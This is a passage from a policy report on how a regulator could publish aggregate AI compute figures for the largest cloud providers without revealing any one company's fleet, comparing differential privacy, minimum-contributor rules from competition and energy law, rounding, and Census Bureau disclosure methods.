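3. For each question, it adds new noise to the total, with a scale of 4*c*Δ/ε.
4. It compares the noisy total with the noisy threshold and publishes only "yes" or "no".
5. It stops after *c* "yes" answers.

The privacy loss depends mainly on the number of "yes" answers. If one company's figure were higher by Δ, every "no" would be less likely. If the secret threshold were also higher by Δ, every "no" would be at least as likely as before. The noise makes the higher threshold almost as probable as the original one. This single adjustment covers all the "no" answers, however many there are. Each "yes" needs a separate adjustment to the noise on the total that produced it, so it uses up part of the privacy budget.

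This suits a growing total, because the answer is "no" every quarter until the first "yes", when the protocol can stop. It also makes a binary search ineffective, because the questioner would soon run out of "yes" answers. A questioner could lower the threshold from 17.2 million in small steps until the first "yes", but the noise would keep that answer from locating the total precisely.

With five contributors, however, the noise is enormous. To hide Google's whole fleet, Δ has to be 5 million. With ε = 1 and only one "yes" allowed, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 32 million, more than twice the total. A smaller Δ of 0.5 million would hide only differences of up to a tenth of Google's fleet, but would reduce the standard deviation to 3.2 million. The probability that the protocol says "yes" in a given quarter would then be:

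| True total (millions) | Hiding a whole fleet (Δ = 5 million) | Hiding differences of 0.5 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 39% | 2% |
| 11.0 | 45% | 14% |
| 14.2 | 50% | 53% |
| 20.0 | 60% | 97% |
| 28.0 | 71% | 99.9% |

When differential privacy hides a provider's whole fleet, the yes-or-no answer is barely better than a coin toss. Ah-Fat and Huth's 2019 paper explains that this is because differential privacy works well with many participants but poorly with a few. In a computation with two parties, the result would have to stay almost the same when half of the data changes. Here, the answer would have to be about as likely to be "yes" without Google's 5 million chips as with them, so it can't reliably show whether the total has reached 14 million.

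With the smaller Δ, the answer is useful but often early or late, because the noise is about as large as one quarter's growth. At 11 million, the level one quarter before the true crossing, the chance of a false "yes" is 14 percent. *Instance-Specific Asymmetric Sensitivity in Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that noise from an exponential distribution can replace Laplace noise of the same scale, which would reduce the standard deviation from 3.2 to 2.2 million.

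Reliability over several years is harder to achieve. *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) gives a formula for *m* questions. The probability of a wrong answer, not counting totals within a distance α of the threshold, is at most

2*mc* e^(−αε/(8*c*Δ)).

For 20 quarterly questions, one "yes" and a 5 percent risk of error, α is about 53Δ, or 27 million when Δ is 0.5 million. The formula is cautious, but calculating the margin directly from the noise still gives about 11 million, which is most of the total. With a margin of 1.4 million, a tenth of the threshold, the regulator could hide differences of only about 60,000 chips, or 1 percent of Google's fleet. Doubling the number of questions would raise the formula's α only from 53Δ to 59Δ, but allowing a second "yes" instead would raise it to 118Δ. A series of thresholds at 14, 28 and 56 million would therefore need much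 more noise than a single one.

The technique is also easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six published or proposed versions and found that four don't provide the claimed privacy. Some allow an unlimited number of "yes" answers, and one adds no noise to the individual totals. Another publishes the noisy total along with the "yes", which a regulator might well be tempted to do. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes a safe alternative that stops at the "yes" and then estimates the total separately with new noise, with some additional privacy loss. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a computer-checked proof for a simple version in which the questions are fixed in advance. A regulator with a published threshold and a quarterly schedule could use that version, but would still have to choose between hiding a company's fleet and getting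 a reliable answer.

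## Minimum-participant rules in competition law and energy data

From 1975 to 1988, tractor makers in the United Kingdom shared detailed sales figures through their trade association. In 1992 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, prohibited them from sharing recent sales figures for individual companies. It still let them share industry totals, provided that each total covered at least ten tractors. Other authorities have required three, five or fifteen contributors for similar totals, sometimes with a limit on how large any one contributor may be. Authorities set these minimums to guard against different risks, so a regulator can't simply apply one of them to compute figures.

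### The tractor exchange

The European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) ended the practice. The market was small, at about 20,000 new tractors a year, and concentrated. The four largest suppliers, including Ford and John Deere, each had 15 to 25 percent of sales and together about 80 percent. The exchange's eight members made 87 to 88 percent of all sales.

The data came from the forms that dealers filled in to register new tractors with the government. A computer bureau processed the forms and told each member exactly how many tractors every other member had sold, by model and by area, down to groups of neighbouring postcodes. National figures were available daily. Members could also get totals for the whole industry, broken down by horsepower, area and week.

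Prices in this market were easy to find out, because suppliers had list prices and a telephone call would reveal the usual discount. The Commission considered exact sales volumes the only important information that was hard to get. If a supplier cut its prices in one county, its rivals would see its sales rise there and could match the cut in that county alone. The supplier would gain little, so it had less reason to cut prices. Cloud providers similarly publish list prices but keep the size of their fleets private.

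The Commission did not object in principle to industry totals. But it thought a total of fewer than ten tractors carried a high risk of revealing a competitor's exact sales, because a supplier could compare the total with its own sales. If three tractors were sold in an area and Ford had sold two of them, Ford would know that a rival had sold the third, and its local dealer could probably guess which rival.

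Dividing the 20,000 tractors evenly gives an idea of which totals the rule would block:

| Area | Tractors per year | Per month | Per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 20,000 | 1,667 | 385 |
| One of 10 regions | 2,000 | 167 | 38 |
| One of about 120 dealer territories | 167 | 14 | 3 |
| One of 8,250 postcode areas | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A typical dealer territory would pass with monthly totals but not with weekly ones, and a breakdown by horsepower would make many of the monthly totals too small as well.

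This rule is weak because it counts tractors rather than sellers. According to the decision, only two or three suppliers competed in some territories and horsepower classes. If two suppliers sold 12 tractors between them, the total would pass the rule, and each could subtract its own sales to get the other's. A minimum number of units would be useless for compute, since every hyperscaler has at least a million H100-equivalents.

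The Commission also accepted an annual exchange of each company's own figures, by model and region, once they were a year old. It did so even though flat or falling demand made the members' sales in one year a good guide to their sales in the next.

### How the courts reasoned

John Deere challenged the decision and lost in the Court of First Instance in 1994. It appealed, and the European Court of Justice upheld the result in *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998). Both courts accepted that openness normally strengthens competition when there are many sellers, because no seller learns enough to predict what the others will do. But in a highly concentrated market, frequent exchanges of exact figures reveal each company's position and strategy to its rivals.

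John Deere argued that nobody had proved actual harm, and that newcomers had won more than 30 percent of the market since the exchange began. The Court of Justice replied that potential effects were enough. It also distinguished the case from an earlier one about wood pulp producers who announced prices every quarter, because buyers could use those announcements, while only members of the exchange received the tractor data.

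Competition law treats a figure more favourably if customers can see it too, which conflicts with keeping each contributor's own figure private. If a regulator published a compute total instead of giving it only to the five hyperscalers, their customers could use it in negotiations, but Nvidia could also use it to estimate individual fleets.

The tractor makers also argued that their data came from a government department. The Commission answered that a public authority can itself be suspected of breaking EU law if it makes individual companies' figures available to an industry. A compute regulator's involvement therefore wouldn't automatically make an exchange legal.

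### Five contributors, none above 25 percent

The best-known American rule comes from statements on health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 1996. Hospitals often took part in surveys of prices and wages, and wanted to know which were safe. The agencies said they would normally not challenge a survey if its data were more than three months old and each statistic had at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25 percent of it. Lawyers in other industries adopted the same test.

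A total for the five hyperscalers has enough contributors, but it fails because Google's 35 percent share is over the limit. Microsoft's share, at 24 percent, is just under it. Adding smaller companies hardly helps. With CoreWeave and xAI, the total would rise from 14.2 to about 15.6 million H100-equivalents, and Google would still have 32 percent.

For Google's 5.0 million to be no more than a quarter of the total, the total would have to be at least 20 million. That is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for the entire world, so even a total that included every AI chip would only just pass, and an error of a few percent in Google's figure could put its share above a quarter.

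The test defined a safety zone, and the agencies judged surveys outside it case by case, so failing the test did not by itself make a survey illegal. The agencies have since withdrawn the zone. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), both agencies withdrew the health-care statements in 2023 and their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidelines.

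Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the treatment of aggregated data depends on how difficult it is to attribute the data to individual companies. The guidelines don't set a minimum number of contributors.

### What the Agri Stats case adds

The clearest recent statement of the American position comes from the Agri Stats case. Agri Stats collected data directly from the accounts of competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their prices, costs and output. Economic Liberties (2026), an advocacy group that condemned the settlement of the case, reports that the participants made more than 90 percent of US sales of broiler chicken and turkey and 80 percent of pork sales.

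According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the reports showed a processor how its price for a product compared with the national average and where it ranked, for example fifth out of six. Some product categories had only two processors, so if both sold similar amounts, each could work out the other's price from the average.

A processor that knew its price was low could raise it with little fear of losing customers. The government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports showed as low as to cut one they showed as high. He also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent, after the reports stopped. Agri Stats denied that there was evidence of higher prices across the market. The court refused to decide the case in the company's favour without a trial, but the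 parties settled before the trial, so no judge has ruled on these estimates.

The case also shows how information about capacity can weaken competition even if nobody learns a particular rival's figure. According to the complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the head of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms told investors in 2009 that it made no sense to increase production, because he had concluded from Agri Stats data that "nobody's going to ramp up".

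A compute total could have a similar effect. Suppose the five-company total rises by only 1 million in a quarter, and Microsoft accounts for 400,000 of that. Microsoft then knows its four rivals together added 600,000. It can conclude that it could build more slowly without falling behind, even if it doesn't know how many of the 600,000 were Google's.

The proposed settlement, which the parties filed in May 2026 and which needs the court's approval, bans the price reports altogether. Other reports may continue under several limits:

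- The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if they reflect decisions about production.
- Some reports must draw on at least three processors, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).
- Agri Stats may not disclose which processors, or how many, are behind a figure.
- It must sell its reports to anyone who is interested, including meat buyers.

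The minimum of three is lower than the five in the health-care statements, but it applies to one company whose most harmful product is gone. WilmerHale points out that the settlement isn't general guidance. In its own explanation, the Justice Department avoids fixed numbers, treats the level of detail and the age of the data as matters of degree, and warns that even averages can carry some risk. It also considers data riskier when competitors trust them. A compute regulator would want to audit the companies' entries to make sure the total was right, but the audit would also make the total more useful to rivals.

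### Fifteen customers, none above 15 percent

Cities, researchers and building owners ask energy companies for consumption data, but a total over a few customers could reveal when a family is at home or how busy a factory is. Some US utility regulators therefore use a 15/15 rule, which lets a utility release a total only if it covers at least 15 customers and none used more than 15 percent of the energy.

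Compute figures cannot meet this rule. For Google's fleet to make up at most 15 percent of the total, the total would have to be at least 33 million H100-equivalents, but only about 20 million existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

British network companies considered a far lower number when the country began to install smart meters, which report electricity use throughout the day. In 2015 a study for their industry body, the Energy Networks Association, concluded that adding up the readings from just two households would protect privacy. Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues tested this with real consumption data in *Two Is Not Enough* (2017). They point out that if one person works days and the other nights, the combined curve can still show when each is at home.

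Their test is a guessing game:

1. An attacker receives the electricity use of two households over one day, in 15-minute steps.
2. The experimenter secretly picks one of the two and adds its curve to those of other, randomly chosen households.
3. The attacker sees only the combined curve and guesses which of the two households is in it.

Buescher and colleagues measure exposure by the attacker's "advantage", which is 0 for an attacker who guesses blindly and is right half the time, and 100 percent for one who is always right. They played the game 5,000 times for each group size, using data from 707 American households. Their best attacker looked for peaks in the combined curve and checked how well the curve around each peak matched the two candidates.

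| Households in the total | Attacker's advantage | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 79% | 90% |
| 10 | 63% | 82% |
| 23 | 50% | 75% |
| 50 | 29% | 65% |
| 92 | 20% | 60% |
| 258 | 10% | 55% |

With 15 households, the attacker would be right between 75 and 82 percent of the time, so the 15/15 rule would offer little protection for data this detailed. But many utilities release only monthly or yearly totals, which have no daily curve to recognise.

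The attacker in this game knows both candidates' exact curves, which a real attacker would rarely have. But it knows almost nothing about the other households, while an energy company has everyone's past bills. Buescher and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the attacker knows only one household's curve and must decide whether the total includes it. The attacker did worse but still clearly better than chance, even with 20 households.

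Even when the meters reported only every four hours, the attacker still had an advantage of 50 percent in a group of two households. In groups of ten or more, the reporting interval made little difference. The length of the record mattered more. In a group of ten, the advantage was 63 percent with a full day of data and 41 to 44 percent with six hours.

In another experiment, the attacker had to tell whether a particular appliance had been running in one of the homes. The attacker could often detect an electric furnace even in a group of more than ten households. An appliance's maximum load best predicted whether the attacker would detect it. A large, sudden change is easy to spot in a total even when many homes contribute to it.

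These percentages can't be applied directly to hyperscalers, because everybody would know which five companies were in a compute total and only the amount each one had would be secret. A single total also has no curve. A regulator that published totals every month for several years would produce one, though, and a company that expands in bursts, like the customer that Nvidia moved between groups, would be easier to trace in it than one that grows steadily.

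### What three, five and fifteen protect against

Statistical offices commonly require a minimum of three contributors so that none can get another's exact figure by subtraction. The health-care minimum of five was meant to keep hospitals from identifying each other's prices and wages and then coordinating them. The designers of Boston's pay survey also recommended five, to protect individual employers. The energy rule's minimum of 15 protects customers who never chose to be included in any statistics, often from people who know something about their habits.

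The rules also differ in whether contributors can waive them. An energy customer can consent to the release of its data, and a company can grant a statistical office a waiver, because those rules protect the contributor. Competition law protects buyers, so the contributors' consent doesn't help. The tractor makers had all agreed to share their sales data, and the Commission treated that agreement as part of the offence. If all five hyperscalers agreed to publish a total, their consent would settle the confidentiality question but might make a competition authority more suspicious.

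As the examples with xAI showed, a minimum number of contributors gives little protection on its own when they differ greatly in size. Even 15 contributors may not be enough. If a total combined Google, Microsoft and 13 small cloud companies with 50,000 H100-equivalents each, Microsoft's upper estimate of Google's fleet would be only 13 percent too high.

A limit on size prevents this. If no contributor has more than a share *s* of the total, the two largest have at most 2*s* together, and everyone else has at least 1 − 2*s*. The second-largest contributor's upper estimate of the largest is then too high by at least

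(1 − 2*s*)/*s* = 1/*s* − 2

as a fraction of the largest contributor's figure. The table gives this guaranteed minimum, along with the error that would remain if the second-largest contributor could estimate the others' combined figure to within 10 percent.

| Rule | Smallest possible error | With the others known to within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 contributors | almost 0 | almost 0 |
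| At least 15 contributors | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| At least 5, none above 25% | 200% | 20% |
| At least 15, none above 15% | 467% | 47% |

Nearly all of this protection comes from the limit on each contributor's share. A 25 percent limit by itself requires at least four contributors, and a 15 percent limit requires at least seven. The limit has to be well below half, because at 50 percent two companies could account for almost all of the total and work out each other's figures.

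For the five hyperscalers, the corresponding errors are 116 and 12 percent. The total therefore gives Google about half the protection that the 25 percent limit would guarantee.

### Whether strict rules would suppress everything

One objection to these rules is that they would never allow a compute total to be published. This is true of the 15/15 rule and nearly true of the five-firm rule. No choice of hyperscalers would bring Google's share down to 25 percent, and without Google, Microsoft would have 37 percent of the remaining 9.2 million. The public would learn nothing about the most concentrated part of the industry, where it may have the strongest reason to want information.

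The objection is a good reason not to copy the limits mechanically. They were meant for prices, wages and household data, and the p% rule would allow the five-company total to be published at ordinary settings. But the total fails the 25 percent limit because Google is so large that errors in estimating the other companies' figures would do little to hide Google's. A regulator that drops the limit should reduce this exposure in another way, such as by delaying the total, including more companies or rounding the result.

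The health-care rule required data to be three months old, the Agri Stats settlement generally requires 45 days, and the tractor decision allowed individual figures after a year. A delay helps more when the figures go out of date quickly. AI computing capacity grows by about 16 percent in 45 days, 35 percent in three months and 230 percent in a year.

As in the earlier examples, suppose an exact five-company total reduces Microsoft's error in estimating Google's fleet from 10 percent to 5.8 percent, as of the date the total covers. To estimate Google's fleet today, Microsoft also has to guess how much it has grown since then. Suppose this guess adds an error of 20 percent for each year of delay, and proportionally less for shorter delays.

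| Delay | Microsoft's error about Google today, without the total | With the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| 45 days | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 3 months | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| 1 year | 22.4% | 20.8% |

A delay of 45 days would achieve very little. A total published after a year would hardly improve Microsoft's knowledge of Google's current fleet, though it would still show how large that fleet had been. That information could stay useful for longer than the table suggests, because companies plan data centers years ahead. The Justice Department similarly notes that if contracts come up for renewal only once a year, prices from several months ago may still be current.

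The regulator could receive the total at once, even if it waited a year to publish it. By then, actual capacity would be more than three times the published figure, so the public would get a badly outdated number.

Adding companies to a combined total makes each company's compute harder to infer if rivals are unsure how much the added companies have. Owners outside the big five have about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. If Microsoft could estimate that amount only with a standard error of 20 percent, a worldwide total would reduce the error in its estimate of Google's compute from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. With a standard error of 10 percent, the worldwide total would reduce it to 8.1 percent. A five-company total would reduce it to 5.8 percent.

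This would be excellent protection, but the regulator would need entries from Chinese companies, governments and hundreds of smaller owners. It could more easily persuade a few companies like CoreWeave to take part, but they would add little uncertainty. A regulator that wants to know how much the five largest companies own also couldn't work it out from a worldwide total.

**Rounding.** The protocol could round the total before releasing it, so that nobody ever sees the exact figure. With the same assumptions about what Microsoft knows, the effect would be:

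| Rounded to the nearest | Published figure (millions) | Possible range (millions) | Microsoft's error about Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not rounded | 14.2 | 14.2 | 5.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 13.5–14.5 | 6.8% |
| 2 million | 14 | 13–15 | 8.6% |
| 5 million | 15 | 12.5–17.5 | 9.9% |

Rounding to the nearest 5 million would remove almost all of the information about Google. It would also make the total much less precise, since the upper end of the range is 1.4 times the lower end. But at current growth rates, the total increases by that factor in three to four months, so readers would lose about as much precision as if they had an exact figure and didn't know whether it came from the start or the end of the last quarter. For most public purposes, this seems better than a year's delay.

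The regulator would have to increase the rounding step as the total grows, because a step of 5 million is only 10 percent of a total of 50 million. It could publish the nearest value on a fixed scale, such as 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40 million, where each value is about 1.4 times the last. A change in the published value would then reveal about as much as the first "yes" to a threshold question.

Rounding also limits what differencing reveals. The four-company totals with and without Google, 13.15 and 8.15 million, become 15 and 10 million when rounded to the nearest 5 million. The difference is still 5 million, but the true difference could be anywhere between 0 and 10 million.

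## Noise and query budgets in US business statistics

Rounding hides a company's figure only from rivals that are unsure about the other companies' figures. If Microsoft knew exactly how many chips Amazon, Meta and Oracle own, it could work out from a total rounded to 14 million (so between 13 and 15 million) that Google has between 3.8 and 5.8 million. Differential privacy adds random noise instead, which limits what anyone can learn about a company no matter how much they know about the others. Researchers at the US Census Bureau and its contractors adapted it to business statistics, where a few very large employers cause the same problem as the hyperscalers. In June 2026 the government banned the use of noise in the bureau's statistics.

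### How much noise hides a company

Let *D* and *D′* be two possible sets of entries that differ only in one company's figure. A procedure *M* that publishes a randomised result is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

So no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one figure as with the other. Suppose a rival thinks two figures for Google are equally likely. The table shows how sure the rival can become of either figure after seeing the result.

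| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

The limit applies even to a rival that knows every other company's figure, so the regulator would no longer have to guess how accurately the companies can estimate one another's figures (*q*). Under the pq rule, the value of *q* decided whether the five-company total was safe.

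The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, which for a total is the largest difference in one company's figure that the regulator wants to hide. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number *z* with the probability density

(1/2*b*) e^(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* = Δ/ε.

Changing a company's figure by Δ shifts this distribution by Δ, which changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*), or e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × Δ/ε.

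Hiding a contribution of up to 5 million H100-equivalents (Google's whole fleet) at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7.1 million. That is half of the 14.2 million total, and the published total would have a 3 percent chance of being negative. Hiding a difference of only 0.5 million takes a standard deviation of 0.71 million, or 5 percent of the total, and the published figure would then be within 1.5 million of the true total 95 percent of the time.

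The smaller noise also hides Google's whole fleet, but only at ε = 10, which is almost no protection. Readers would struggle to tell whether Google has 5.0 or 5.5 million chips, but could easily tell whether it has 5 or 10 million.

Suppose again that Microsoft can estimate each rival's fleet with a standard error of 10 percent:

| Standard deviation of the noise (millions) | As a share of the total | Microsoft's error about Google |
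| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 0% | 5.8% |
| 0.71 | 5% | 8.4% |
| 2.8 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 7.1 | 50% | 10.0% |

Rounding to the nearest 2 million gave 8.6 percent, slightly better than noise of 0.71 million. Rounding also never changes the total by more than 1 million, while the noise would do so 14 percent of the time. Rounding is therefore the better choice against a rival with these particular uncertainties, but noise is more useful against better-informed rivals and when the regulator publishes more than one answer.

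### How a query budget works

If the protocol publishes two results with independent noise, the ratios of their probabilities multiply, and because e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂), the privacy losses add up. This property, known as composition, lets the regulator set a precise query budget. The regulator chooses a total ε in advance, subtracts each answer's privacy loss from it and stops answering queries when none is left. Limits on overlap between groups prevent only exact disclosure, while a budget also limits what people can estimate from any combination of totals.

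The cost is that each answer needs more noise. If *k* answers share a budget of ε = 1 equally, each has a loss of 1/*k* and needs *k* times the noise:

| Answers | Noise to hide 5 million (millions) | Noise to hide 0.5 million (millions) | The latter as a share of 14.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 5% |
| 4 | 28 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 12 | 85 | 8.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 141 | 14.1 | 100% |

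With four quarterly answers, the difference between two consecutive totals would have an error of about 4 million. The five companies would add roughly 5 million in a quarter at current growth rates, so readers could barely see the growth. (The sparse vector technique avoids much of this cost, but it gives only yes-or-no answers.)

Normally distributed noise can grow more slowly as the number of answers increases. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant Census Bureau researchers use, measures the privacy loss by ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The values of ρ also add up, but because σ is squared, four answers need only twice the noise of one. With Δ = 0.5 million and a total budget of ρ = 0.5, each of four answers would have noise of 1.0 million, or 7 percent of the total. The drawback is that the privacy loss has no fixed limit like e^ε, so an unusual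 result can reveal more.

### Why more contributors would help

The noise depends on the largest contribution and not on the total. With Laplace noise that hides a whole contribution, the relative error is

√2 × (largest contributor's share of the total)/ε.

With ε = 1, the error is 0.14 percent for 1,000 equal contributors and 35 percent for four. Unequal sizes increase the error, because the largest of the four then has more than a quarter of the total. Without Oracle, for example, Google would have 38 percent of the total and the error would be 54 percent.

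The error would fall to 5 percent only if no company had more than 3.5 percent of the total. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so even a worldwide total would have an error of 35 percent.

### Splitting large employers into pieces

The Census Bureau's annual County Business Patterns tables list the number of business establishments, their employees and their payrolls, by area and industry. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or a hospital. Federal law forbids the bureau from publishing data that would disclose an individual employer's operations. Most establishments are tiny, but one hospital or large retailer may provide most of the jobs in a rural area.

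*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of four retailers with 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees. At ε = 1, hiding the largest retailer would take noise of about 1,400, more than the total of 1,020. The usual remedy is to cap large figures. A cap of 10 reduces the noise to 14, but the capped figures add up to only 30.

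Seeman and colleagues' alternative is per-record differential privacy, which allows a greater privacy loss for larger contributors. They split each establishment into pieces no larger than some threshold and add enough noise to hide one piece. An establishment with *k* pieces then has a loss of *k*ε, or *k*²ρ in the variant with normal noise. Splitting the hyperscalers' fleets into pieces of up to 0.5 million, with ε = 1 for each piece, would give:

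| Company | Pieces | Privacy loss ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 10 | 10 | 22,000 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 7 | 1,100 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Oracle | 3 | 3 | 20 |

The noise is the same 0.71 million as before. The method lets each company know what protection it has, but doesn't make the total safer. The regulator could publish the formula, which Seeman and colleagues call a policy function, but not the losses in the table, because a loss of 7 would reveal that Microsoft has between 3.0 and 3.5 million chips.

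Seeman and colleagues tested the method on simulated figures with a few extremely large values. At ρ = 1 for each piece, the median error of the totals was 10 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of the records had a privacy loss above ρ = 1. They also tested it on a synthetic version of County Business Patterns, using totals for at least 100 establishments. With caps of 100, 300 or 1,000 employees, most employment totals were off by more than 5 percent, while splitting gave far smaller errors.

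### Making the loss grow more slowly

Squaring the number of pieces makes the privacy loss very large for the biggest employers. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six establishments, five with 5 to 30 employees and one with 10,000. If each piece has at most 10 employees, the largest establishment's privacy loss is a million times that of the smallest.

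One of the two proposed kinds of mechanism adds noise from a fat-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are more common than with normally distributed noise. This reduces how much a big employer's figure changes the probabilities of the possible results.

Finley and colleagues tested such noise on 323,402 simulated establishments with a median of 2 employees and a maximum of 19,589. The noise for employment totals always had a standard deviation of 1.4 employees. By their formulas, the largest establishment's privacy loss is 96 million with normal noise and 390 or 58 with the two fat-tailed versions. Even a loss of 58 gives no meaningful protection, because with noise of one or two employees, anyone who knew the employment of the smaller establishments in the same total could work out the largest one's workforce almost exactly.

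Fat tails would help Google only a little. With the same noise of 0.71 million, one version would reduce Google's loss from 10 to 8.8 but raise Oracle's from 2.1 to 4.0. Oracle's loss without splitting is 2.1 because its fleet is 2.1 times 0.5 million. The method is meant for data in which the largest contributor is thousands of times the size of a typical one, but Google is only about five times the size of Oracle.

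Their other mechanism transforms the total, for example by taking its fourth root, then adds normal noise and reverses the transformation. With six establishments, this reduces the largest one's privacy loss from 1,000,000 to 12.5. But by their formula, the total of 10,070 employees would have an error of about 8,800, compared with 7 for splitting. Adding normal noise of that size directly to the total would have reduced the loss to 0.65.

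The fourth-root method makes more sense for tables with many small totals, because it adds less noise to smaller totals. Even so, in the test on simulated business data, only the largest fifth of the totals had errors that were mostly below 10 percent. A regulator that publishes one large compute total would have no reason to use this method.

### What the Census Bureau could have protected

Beckom, Sexton and Caruso (2023), in *New Formal Privacy Methods for Business Populations*, presented the bureau's plans for County Business Patterns. They calculated the budget needed to give 95 percent of the table's cells an error of at most 10 percent. (A cell is a figure for one industry in one area.)

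| Cells that have to meet the target | Total budget ρ |
| --- | --- |
| All, even with one establishment | 22,997 |
| At least 10 establishments | 68 |
| At least 25 establishments | 12 |
| At least 100 establishments | 1.0 |

Each budget covers four statistics, whose privacy losses add up. A budget of ρ = 1.0 gives reasonable protection, but the figures would be accurate only for cells with many more contributors than any hyperscaler total could have.

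More noise would protect more establishments, but the largest are hard to protect at any useful level of accuracy. In the next table, which uses annual payroll for county and industry cells, an establishment counts as poorly protected if the noise is less than 1 percent of its payroll.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Median error, cells with 3–9 establishments | Median error, cells with 25–99 establishments | Poorly protected establishments |
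| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 8% | 1% | 103,250 |
| $1 million | 80% | 6% | 5,651 |
| $10 million | over 100% | 63% | 147 |

Even in the first row, the noise protects nearly 99 percent of the almost 8 million establishments. But Beckom and colleagues warned that "very large establishments will not have adequate protection". In their example, a cell contains three establishments, with 75, 150 and 30,000 employees. The method would publish a total of about 30,200, give or take 37, so everyone would know the largest employer's workforce to within a fraction of a percent.

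They proposed adding more noise to cells with few establishments. In the example, the published total would become 28,500, give or take about 4,700. The extra noise depends on the noisy total, not on the largest establishment's true size, and the formal guarantee doesn't cover it. So for a cell with three contributors, useful protection came from noise outside the per-record method.

### The older methods and the 2026 ban

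The bureau had protected County Business Patterns with noise long before this. According to the Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology*, the bureau originally withheld cells that failed a p% or dominance rule. From the 2007 edition, it multiplied each establishment's figures by a random factor before making the tables, and marked whether the noise had changed each published figure by less than 2 percent, by 2 to 5 percent, or by more. Since the 2017 edition, it has also left out cells with fewer than three establishments.

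A compute regulator could use random factors too. If the protocol multiplied each fleet by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the five-company total would be off by about 0.4 million, or 3 percent. Microsoft's estimate of Google's fleet would be off by 7.3 percent, compared with 5.8 percent if the total were exact. As long as the protocol used the same factors in every total for that date, subtracting one total from another could reveal only Google's altered figure.

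Seeman and colleagues object that neither the random factors nor the older suppression rules have a formal guarantee, and that both methods can reveal definite facts about large contributors. For example, if Google's altered figure were 5.35 million and everyone knew the range of the factors, Google's true figure would have to be between 4.9 and 5.9 million. Suppression adds no noise, but when there is only one total, it means publishing nothing.

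In April 2023, the Census Bureau announced in *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* that it aimed to use differential privacy for the 2022 edition. It published demonstration tables based on synthetic data and asked for comments. But this per-record method didn't replace the random factors, and the government has now ruled out both. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to the main provisions, which Desfontaines quotes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the agencies must prefer "coarsening", may suppress figures only as a last resort and may not use noise for any statistical product.

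Coarsening means publishing less detail, and the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives rounding as an example. The bureau says that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. In August 2026 it was still looking for alternatives for County Business Patterns. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the bureau's leaders said they weren't discontinuing any data products.

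Critics expect the ban to do more harm than good. APDU (2026), an association of public data users, predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. EIG's *a new threat to economic data* points out that data users had mainly worried about differential privacy, but that the order also bans the simpler random factors that several business statistics have used for years.

These criticisms seem right for small areas, where coarser tables could remove the local detail that makes the data useful. The ban would matter less for a single compute total, because the order would allow rounding. Rounding to the nearest 2 million protects Google about as well as noise of 0.71 million, if the assumptions about what Microsoft knows are correct.

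*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) develops a noise method for employment and wage statistics from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which belongs to a different department from the two agencies. The method makes two figures hard to tell apart if their square roots are close, so a larger company gets a wider margin in absolute terms but a smaller one as a percentage. If Oracle's margin were 10 percent, or about 105,000 chips, Google's would be about 226,000 chips, or 4.5 percent.

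### Whether Google should accept weaker protection

Per-record privacy gives the largest contributor the weakest guarantee. Finley and colleagues defend this for business data by arguing that large firms often have to publish such information anyway, so further disclosure harms them less. This argument is weaker for the hyperscalers, which keep their chip counts private, and especially for Google, because a five-company total reveals the most about its figure.

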